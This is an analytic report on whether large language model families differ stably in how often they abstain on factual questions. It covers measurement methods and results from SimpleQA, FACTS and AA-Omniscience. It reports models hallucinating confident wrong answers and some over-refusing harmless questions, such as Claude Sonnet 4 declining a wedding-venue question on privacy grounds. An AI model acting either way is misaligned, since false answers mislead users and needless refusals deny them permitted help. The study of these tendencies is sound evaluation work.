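# Whether the Tendency to Abstain Is a Stable Trait of Model Families

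## What abstention is and what a stable family trait would look like

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers questions by producing text from patterns learned in training. When it lacks a fact, it can reply that it does not know, which researchers call an abstention, or it can still produce a fluent answer, which will often be wrong. Researchers call a confident wrong answer a hallucination.

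Models differ widely in how often they abstain, and people often credit the difference to the developer. On this view, Anthropic's Claude models abstain when in doubt, while OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models guess. OpenAI (2025) gives evidence for part of this view from a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. On tests of factual recall without web access, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the time. On one of those tests, OpenAI's own models "nearly always attempt to answer". OpenAI described "two families of reasoning models" (models that work through a problem in text before answering) with different approaches to the same difficulty. It also warned against sweeping claims, because differences in access and its familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison hard.

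The exercise covered two Claude models and four OpenAI models, all from one period, on two sets of questions. A family trait would also have to appear on other subjects, in later versions and on other tests. Checking whether it does requires deciding carefully what to count.

### The outcomes of a factual question

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, adds a category for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a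 source, the reply counts as an abstention.

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Abstention rate = a / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right, so it describes what the model does when it does not know the answer. Others define the term differently. OpenAI, for example, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and the two figures can differ widely for the same model.

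An abstention is also different from a refusal on safety grounds, though testers sometimes call both "refusals" and the two can be hard to separate. In the joint exercise, one question was which building an Indian YouTuber had married in. Claude Opus 4 named the building, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds. OpenAI listed Sonnet 4's reply among its examples of surprising refusals. Counting such replies as abstentions overstates how often a model declined for lack of knowledge.

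Abstaining can also be right when none of the available answers is correct. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) create this situation by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions. They call it a false abstention when a model abstains even though the correct option is present.

### Why a raw abstention rate is not enough

Suppose two models each get 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and model B answers 20 correctly. Each model abstains on half of the rest and answers the other half incorrectly.

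| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 20 | 40 |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The two models behave identically when they lack the answer, but model B lacks it twice as often, so its abstention rate makes it look twice as cautious. Counting wrong answers as a share of all questions would also make model B look more prone to hallucinate.

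Models with equal knowledge can also behave very differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), sorts responses into those that match the entity's description, those that are hallucinated and those that abstain. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both gave matching responses to 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, so they abstained on about 31% and 3%. By the formula above, their hallucination rates are 49% and 96%, a difference that comes from their disposition to guess rather than from their knowledge.

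The hallucination rate is therefore the better measure of disposition, but it still depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose, for example, that a model follows one fixed rule and answers whenever it is at least 50% confident, which is sensible if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. Its confidence is also accurate, so it is right on 90% of the answers it holds with 90% confidence. This model receives three sets of 100 questions.

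- In a familiar set, it is 90% confident on 80 questions and 20% confident on the other 20. It answers the 80, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 8/28, or 29%.
- In a borderline set, it is 90% confident on only 20 questions, 60% confident on another 60 and 20% confident on the rest. It again abstains on 20, but now gets 26 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 57%.
- In an obscure set, it is 90% confident on 20 questions and 20% confident on the other 80. It gets 2 wrong and abstains on 80, so its hallucination rate falls to 2%.

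A model's abstention rate can change with the difficulty of the questions even if its rule for abstaining stays the same. Harder questions can raise or lower the rate, depending on whether they leave the model partly sure of the answer or with no idea of it. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold for questions of different difficulty. Researchers can partly correct for difficulty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a measure of each question's difficulty in its analysis of abstention, to separate the effect of a model's confidence from that of the question.

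### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

The 50% in this example is a threshold, the level of confidence a model must have before it answers. A model with a higher threshold abstains more. But a model can also abstain on the wrong questions, and measuring the threshold alone would not show this.

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on perception. A listener may often report hearing a faint tone because they hear well or because they are quick to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies it to language models that answer factual questions. Cacioli argues that the distinction matters because a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones needs better training, whereas one that can, but expresses its confidence badly, only needs recalibrating.

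The theory requires some cases in which the model should abstain and some in which it should answer. If abstention is the response of interest, an abstention is a hit when the model should abstain and a false alarm when it should answer. *H* is the share of should-abstain cases in which the model abstains, and *FA* is the share of should-answer cases in which it abstains.

The theory supposes that each case gives the model some amount of evidence in favor of abstaining, and that the model abstains whenever the amount passes a fixed point. The evidence varies from case to case, so the two kinds of case form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the fixed point relative to the midpoint between them. (This *c* has nothing to do with the count of correct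 answers above.) The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Thus z(0.50) = 0, because half of the area lies to the left of the center, while z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.02) about −2.05. Three invented models, each with equal numbers of the two kinds of case, show how the measures work.

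| | Abstains when it should (H) | Abstains when it should not (FA) | Overall abstention rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 84% | 16% | 50% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Model D | 50% | 2% | 26% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Model E | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Models C and D tell the two kinds of case apart about equally well, but model D has a higher evidence threshold for abstaining. Models C and E abstain equally often, but model E tells the cases apart no better than chance. This is why Wilcox and colleagues hold that frequent abstention does not by itself demonstrate sensitivity.

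The sign of the criterion *c* depends on which response a paper counts as the hit, which can mislead readers who compare papers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with software tools, counts an abstention as the hit, so a positive *c* means that a model leans toward acting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts acting as the hit, so a positive *c* means that a model leans toward holding back. Swapping the roles replaces *H* with 1 − *FA* and *FA* with 1 − *H*, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*. For the same behavior, Model D's criterion is +1.03 under the convention in *AgentAbstain* and −1.03 under the one in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*.

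When a model never makes a false alarm, or never misses, *z* becomes infinite. A common repair is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and to do the same for false alarms. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this repair to safety refusals. A model with no false alarms in 100 cases then gets a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. The formulas also assume the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested three small open models on two sets of trivia and search questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. His setup differs from an abstention test because he used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. Still, his result is a reason to treat small differences in d′ or *c* as approximate.

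A more serious limit is that nobody can sort ordinary factual questions into those a model should answer and those it should not, because an abstention hides whether the model knew the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gets around this by repeating true-or-false questions on which models had abstained, this time without the option "Unknown". If a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest, it should be right on α + ½(1 − α) of them, so α equals twice its accuracy minus one. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across six combinations of model and dataset, which implies that the models knew between 5% and 67% of the answers they had withheld. Some abstentions are therefore false even on tests that cannot detect them. On those tests the hallucination rate has to serve as a rough stand-in for the threshold, because d′ and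 *c* can be calculated only when a test includes both kinds of question.

### What counts as a family

In the claim about Claude, GPT and Gemini, a family is all the models one developer sells under one name. But people also use the word to mean a single generation of models, models of one size across several generations, or all models built from the same base model, which is the network before a developer adapts it for particular uses.

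These groupings overlap but are not identical. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares models' outputs to draw family trees like those in evolutionary biology. The trees largely matched the known families. Claude had its own branch, and Google's older Palm models shared one with Gemini. But Meta's Llama models also split into subfamilies by version and size. Models from different companies can also be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found statistical evidence that Meta's Llama-2-70B and a leaked model from the French developer Mistral were not independent of each other. Two developers' models may therefore be similar because they share an ancestor, and one developer's models may differ because they were built on different base models.

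For the same reason, models in the same family do not count as separate pieces of evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if models chose at random. After allowing for accuracy and other features, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the same-company effect was smaller, at 2.2 points. More accurate models also tended to share errors regardless of who made them, so even models from rival developers are not fully independent.

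Kim and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than abstentions, but the lesson very likely applies to both. If three Claude models from the same year abstain at similar rates, their agreement is closer to one observation made three times than to three independent confirmations. The models may share data, a base model and a training method, and a developer can change any of these in the next release. Since training can raise or lower a model's threshold for abstaining, similar rates among models released around the same time are weak evidence of a lasting family trait.

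### Three tests of stability

A stable family trait should survive changes in the conditions under which one measures it. Three kinds of change matter most.

- Across domains: the models and the type of question stay the same while the subject changes, say from law to health. If Claude models abstain more than GPT models in law but less in health, the difference probably has more to do with what each model knows than with a general disposition.
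- Across versions: the benchmark stays the same while a developer's releases succeed one another, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro followed Gemini 3 Pro. If one release can turn a family of guessers into a family of abstainers, the tendency belongs to the version.
- Across benchmarks: the models stay the same while the test changes, for example from trivia to questions without an answer, or to tasks in which the model uses tools. If the families change places, the tendency belongs partly to the test.

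Each of these tests can give one result for the order of the families and another for their level of abstention. Suppose that one family abstains on 60% of questions in law and 30% in health, and another on 40% and 10%. The order is stable, since the first family abstains more in both subjects, but the level is not, since each family's rate falls by 30 points from law to health. A stable order may be enough for someone choosing a family for a task where errors are costly. Predicting how many questions will go unanswered requires a stable level, which is a much stricter condition.

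*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring separately how consistently models keep their rank across conditions and what fraction of the total variation lies between models. Under a policy of deferring when uncertain, rank consistency was perfect, at 1.00, but differences between models made up only 57% of the variation.

The ranking of models is often the only result worth comparing across benchmarks. Abstention and hallucination rates both depend on the share of questions that deserve an abstention and on how hard the questions are, and these vary from test to test. Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion, when calculated from ordinary yes-or-no labels, is also relative to each benchmark's mix of examples, so different benchmarks have no common zero. A model with a criterion of 0.3 on one test and 0.6 on another is therefore not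 necessarily more reluctant to abstain on the second. Prompts and graders also affect the measured rates. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer and use another language model as the grader, while other testers do neither.

### How much of the variation lies between families

Even where one family abstains more than another on average, its members may be so spread out that the family name is of little use for predicting what a given model will do. The family share of variance puts a number on this. It is a use of the statistic eta squared (η²), which, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes the proportion of variance that group membership accounts for:

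Family share of variance = between-family sum of squares / total sum of squares

The total sum of squares adds up the squared differences between each model's abstention rate and the average over all models. The between-family sum is the same calculation with each model's rate replaced by its family's average. If the between-family share of the total is 100%, the members of each family abstain equally often, and if it is 0%, all families have the same average.

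Three families with two models each might have abstention rates of 50% and 40%, 30% and 30%, and 20% and 10%. The family averages are then 45%, 30% and 15%, and the overall average is 30%. The total sum of squares is 400 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 1,000, and the between-family sum is 2 × (225 + 0 + 225) = 900. The family share of the variation is therefore 900 / 1,000 = 90%.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with few models each family's average absorbs part of the chance variation among its members. Randomly assigning family names to *n* models in *k* families would still give an average family share of (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 40% for six models in three families and 29% for eight models in three families. With one model per family, the share is always 100%.

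*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends epsilon squared or omega squared instead of eta squared, which overestimates the true value, especially in small samples. In the example, omega squared lowers the family share from 90% to 81%. Lakens notes that these corrections do not always remove the bias completely, and they cannot make up for a lack of data. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in one kind of hallucination, and 49% of the variance in accuracy on a recognition task, to the identity of the model. Because it tested only six models, it describes the underlying estimates as indicative rather than precise. Comparisons of families have the same weakness, because they often include only two or three models per family, and those models are related.

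The family share also describes one benchmark at a time. Differences between two families could account for 90% of the variance on each of two benchmarks even if the family that abstains more on the first abstains less on the second. A high share is therefore evidence of a stable trait only if the families also keep the same order across benchmarks.

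## Claude and GPT models on short factual questions: SimpleQA and its successors

The claim that Claude models abstain and GPT models guess goes back at least to October 2024, when OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), where they tested four Claude models and four OpenAI models. They reported that the Claude models left questions unattempted more often than the GPT-4o models did.

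### SimpleQA in 2024

OpenAI hired people to write SimpleQA questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. For each question, the writer looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

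A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" means the response neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, so the category includes some vague replies as well as abstentions. A wrong guess counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it.

The table gives the paper's results in percent. The last column adds the hallucination rate, calculated from the other figures. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first and fourth columns.

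| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct when attempted | F-score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 9.2 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 29.3 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 99 |
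| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 69 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 84 |

Every Claude model abstained more often than every OpenAI model. The highest hallucination rate among the Claude models was 51%, and the lowest among the OpenAI models was 69%. The developer accounts for 79% of the variance in hallucination rates, while randomly assigned developer labels would account for 14% on average.

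Abstention rates also vary widely within each family. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the smaller models of their generation, abstained almost twice as often as Claude 3 Opus. This could happen even if all three had the same confidence threshold for answering, because smaller models have less factual knowledge. That explanation does not work for OpenAI's two small models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. They answered about equally few questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini abstained on 0.9% of questions and o1-mini on 28.5%. In *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI suggested that the o1 models, which are reasoning models, may use their reasoning to recognize when they do not know something.

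OpenAI's way of collecting the questions may exaggerate the gap between developers. A question was included only if at least one of the four GPT responses was wrong, so any question on which all four abstained was left out. SimpleQA therefore favors questions on which GPT models guess, with no similar selection for Claude. Wei and colleagues took Claude's low scores as a sign that the questions were also hard for other developers' models, but those scores can't rule out this bias.

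### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

OpenAI also used SimpleQA as one of two hallucination tests in its joint exercise with Anthropic. It compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and the two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. The other test asks for information about real people, such as a date of birth or a short biography, and checks the response against the database Wikidata. A single wrong detail makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

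On the questions about people, the Claude models declined almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Compared with the Claude models, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also hallucinated more. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, did better than both o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o did best of all six models. The contrast between the developers' reasoning models therefore did not extend to all the models OpenAI sold at the time.

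On SimpleQA, both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions. They abstained most on music, the hardest topic for nearly all the models, where Opus 4 declined 62% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives exact error rates for the same models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. o3 answered 47.7% of all questions incorrectly and o4-mini 73.5%, compared with 16.3% for Opus 4 and 21.4% for Sonnet 4. On the original SimpleQA, o4-mini's error rate was 79%, according to a list of developers' published figures compiled by Puneet Anand of the company AIMon.

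OpenAI said that the Claude models "are aware of their uncertainty" but that their many refusals limit their usefulness, especially since the answers they did give were often wrong. It suggested that its own models made errors because they may be optimized for use with web browsing and struggle without it.

Anthropic's half of the exercise covered other behavior, such as cooperation with misuse. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's testing published later in 2025, Anthropic says it trains Claude models to recognize the limits of their knowledge. It describes the ideal as getting as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. Both companies consider an abstention better than an error, but they seem to differ on how much worse it is than a correct answer.

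### SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric

Two question sets from Google extend the comparison to Gemini models and newer Claude and GPT models. Haas and colleagues made the first, SimpleQA Verified, by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), balanced the topics and corrected faulty answers. When choosing between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

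FACTS Parametric, by contrast, consists of 2,104 new questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions that many users ask and kept those with an answer in Wikipedia. They then discarded every question that any of five open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered correctly. This filter treated abstentions and wrong answers the same, so it did not specifically favor questions that invite guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses.

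The table shows both sets of results in percent. In the hallucination rates for FACTS Parametric, the few responses that the grader could not classify count as wrong, which changes the rates by less than a percentage point.

| Model | Verified: correct | Verified: abstained | Verified: hallucination rate | FACTS: correct | FACTS: abstained | FACTS: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
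| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 66.1 | 24 | 20.3 | 45.1 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | – | 33.2 | 29.9 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | – | 28.9 | 31.3 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | 30.5 | 14.0 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 3.0 | 95 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 0.7 | 99 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 92 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 99 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 96 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 3.5 | 95 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 87 |
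| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 5.4 | 89 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 59.6 | 28 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 57.8 | 36 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | – | 43.2 | 11.3 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 16.0 | 82 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 3.1 | 96 | 30.6 | 5.1 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 1.1 | 98 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 76.4 | 1.4 | 94 |

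On FACTS Parametric, whether Claude or GPT abstains more depends on which models are compared. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 45.1% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%, which fits the usual claim that Claude models abstain more. But Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 14.0% and GPT-5 mini on 67.6%, the highest rate of any model on the benchmark. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had abstention rates close to those of the Claude models.

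OpenAI's small reasoning models have in fact swung back and forth. On SimpleQA, o1-mini abstained on 28.5% of questions. On the Verified subset, its successor o4-mini abstained on 3.5% and GPT-5 mini on 59.6%. The change of questions is unlikely to explain swings of this size, because GPT-4o took both tests and abstained on 1.0% and 3.0%. The low rates of o3 and o4-mini also count against OpenAI's early suggestion that reasoning makes models abstain more. (OpenAI later used o4-mini and a GPT-5 mini model to illustrate the benefits of abstaining, a comparison that bears on training.)

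The Claude models changed too. Opus 4.5 abstained half as often as Opus 4.1 on FACTS Parametric but gave slightly fewer correct answers, so wrong answers rose from 37% to 56% of all questions. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.5 tended to get more answers wrong than earlier Claude models on SimpleQA Verified, although not on two other sets of factual questions.

Gemini is the only one of the three families whose models all had similar hallucination rates on FACTS Parametric. Its three models answered between 31% and 76% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were all between 93% and 95%.

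### Did Claude abstain more because it knew less?

In all these tests, the best Claude model answered fewer questions correctly than the best GPT model, so Claude's reputation for abstaining could be partly due to gaps in its factual knowledge.

The objection is partly right. On FACTS Parametric, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained more than three times as often as GPT-5. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Sonnet 4 abstained on 57% and GPT-5 on 30%, which is less than twice as often. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about as often as GPT-5 overall but answered far fewer questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of those failed questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was 80%, compared with 70% for GPT-5, so by this measure the Claude model was more inclined to guess.

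Ignorance cannot explain the whole difference, though, because models with similar scores have very different hallucination rates. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini both answered 20% of the FACTS questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 43% and 87%. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini both answered less than 10% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 21% and 99%. Models outside the Claude family also differ in this way. GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast each answered about 16% of the FACTS questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 20% and 83%.

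These pairs match models by score, which is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Lucky guesses raise a model's score, and abstaining lowers it when the model could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore probably had more knowledge than o4-mini, so its abstentions are even harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge.

### Newer models and the effect of a prompt

More recent results suggest that some Claude models still abstain unusually often when they aren't told to guess. The research organization Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, and the models that Epoch AI retested in August 2026 declined 15% on average.

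Epoch AI retested them because abstentions made it harder to measure knowledge. It tried nine instructions on 12 models and chose one that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. With this instruction, models declined less than 1% of questions on average. These benchmarks therefore measure a default threshold that applies when the user gives no instructions about guessing, and a few words can largely remove it.

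Claude's default has also kept changing. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Two months earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported a surprising number of cases in which that model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

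The result can also depend heavily on the questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for two tests. On Anthropic's set of hard questions, the model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a hallucination rate of 68%. On questions in 12 languages about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one language, it was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%, for a rate of 18%. If the summary is accurate, the same model seems inclined to guess on the first set of questions and to abstain on the second.

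### How far the tests agree, and how independent they are

FACTS also includes a search test, in which models can look things up. Its 1,884 questions often require several steps, and every model uses the same search engine. The next table compares average hallucination rates on this test and the other three. Its last two columns concern only Claude and OpenAI models.

| Test | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini | Family share of variance | Average share with random labels |
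|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 35% | 88% | – | 79% | 14% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 22% | 77% | 92% | 44% | 13% |
| FACTS Parametric | 59% | 74% | 94% | 11% | 11% |
| FACTS Search | 30% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 11% |

On average, Claude models guess least on all four tests. But on FACTS Parametric, the developer's name explains no more of the variance than a random label would, largely because of GPT-5 mini. Without that model, the name would explain 58%. A single release can therefore make the family name almost useless for predicting how a model will behave.

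With search, Claude and OpenAI models again differ clearly. The four Claude models have hallucination rates of 23% to 37%, while OpenAI's range from 59% to 90%, except for GPT-5 mini at 30%. OpenAI's suggestion that its models guess because they lack their browsing tool therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. Gemini's position is less stable, since its models guess more than OpenAI's on average without search and slightly less with it.

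The bias in how OpenAI collected SimpleQA does not explain the gap either. If GPT models had abstained so rarely only because of that bias, they should have abstained much more on FACTS Parametric, whose questions Google selected differently. GPT-4.1 and o3 still abstained on less than 4% of them. The five OpenAI models tested on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric abstained 1 to 8 percentage points more on the latter, while Claude Sonnet 4 abstained 21 points less. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore abstained more than GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified but less on FACTS Parametric.

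The tests also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent tests would be. SimpleQA Verified is a subset of SimpleQA, and the joint exercise also used SimpleQA, with the same two Claude models that Haas and colleagues tested. These three sources are close to one test repeated on successive models. The questions about people and the two FACTS tests are new, but their answers are also mainly short facts such as names, dates and numbers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether results on such questions carry over to long answers.

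Claude's advantage in avoiding wrong answers on trivia did not carry over to another part of the FACTS suite, which asks models to describe and interpret images. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT models favored precision there. Responses from GPT-5 were free of contradictions with the known facts 65% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. However, this measures errors instead of abstentions, and a model can also make fewer errors because it recognizes images better.

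## AA-Omniscience at launch: abstention across six domains

Most of the questions in the tests above are trivia, and the models get no instructions about whether to guess. AA-Omniscience, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, instead covers professional and academic subjects, and its prompt discourages guessing. Its questions fall into six domains, so it could also show whether a model family's tendency to abstain persists across subjects.

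### How the benchmark works

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one text. For instance, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that GPT-5's role could bias the results if the wording suits OpenAI's models.

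Models answer without tools or background documents. The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone and tells the model to be clear if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't mention a penalty or a required level of confidence, so the threshold for abstaining depends on the model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades all responses. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than three other models' did, including GPT-5's. The grading instructions are lenient toward hedged answers. In one example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this reply as an abstention, although Ginet is the correct answer.

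The main score is the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

As before, *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained responses. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

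### The launch results

Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates: 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48% each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. (In their announcement, Jackson and colleagues give Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.) xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 81% at its "high" setting, which makes it reason at length before answering. Jackson and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times Haiku's, which means at least 78%.

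These rates cover only the questions that a model did not get fully right, so they have to be converted to show how often it was wrong overall. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly. It was wrong on 26% of the other 84%, or 22% of all questions, and it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 62%. (With the 28% figure, the shares would be 24% and 60%.) The same calculation for three other models gives the following results, in percent except for the index.

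| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 12 | −10 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 scored similarly on this measure of knowledge, but the share of questions GPT-5 answered incorrectly was 18 percentage points higher. GPT-5 abstained on at most 12% of questions, despite the instruction in the prompt. It had abstained on 13% in FACTS Parametric, so the instruction does not seem to have made it much more cautious, although the questions were different.

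Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but its index was below zero because it answered few questions correctly. Opus 4.1 had the highest index, at 4.8, and the only other models above zero were GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

OpenAI's models also differed from one another. GPT-5.1's score was positive, so it must have given fewer wrong answers than correct ones. Since no model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.1's hallucination rate was at most about 64% (39/61), at least 17 points below that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released only three months earlier.

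Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was also cautious. Its hallucination rate was 51%, only 3 points above those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which were closer to Llama than to Haiku.

### Claude models of different sizes

Haiku's 62% combines abstentions and partly correct answers. Jackson and colleagues report that one model abstained on 58% of the questions and that no other model exceeded 35%. The model at 58% is almost certainly Haiku, since otherwise at least 27% of Haiku's responses would have to be partly correct. If so, about 4% of its responses were partly correct. Opus 4.1, a larger model from the same developer, abstained on no more than 33% of the questions, so Haiku abstained at least 25 points more often.

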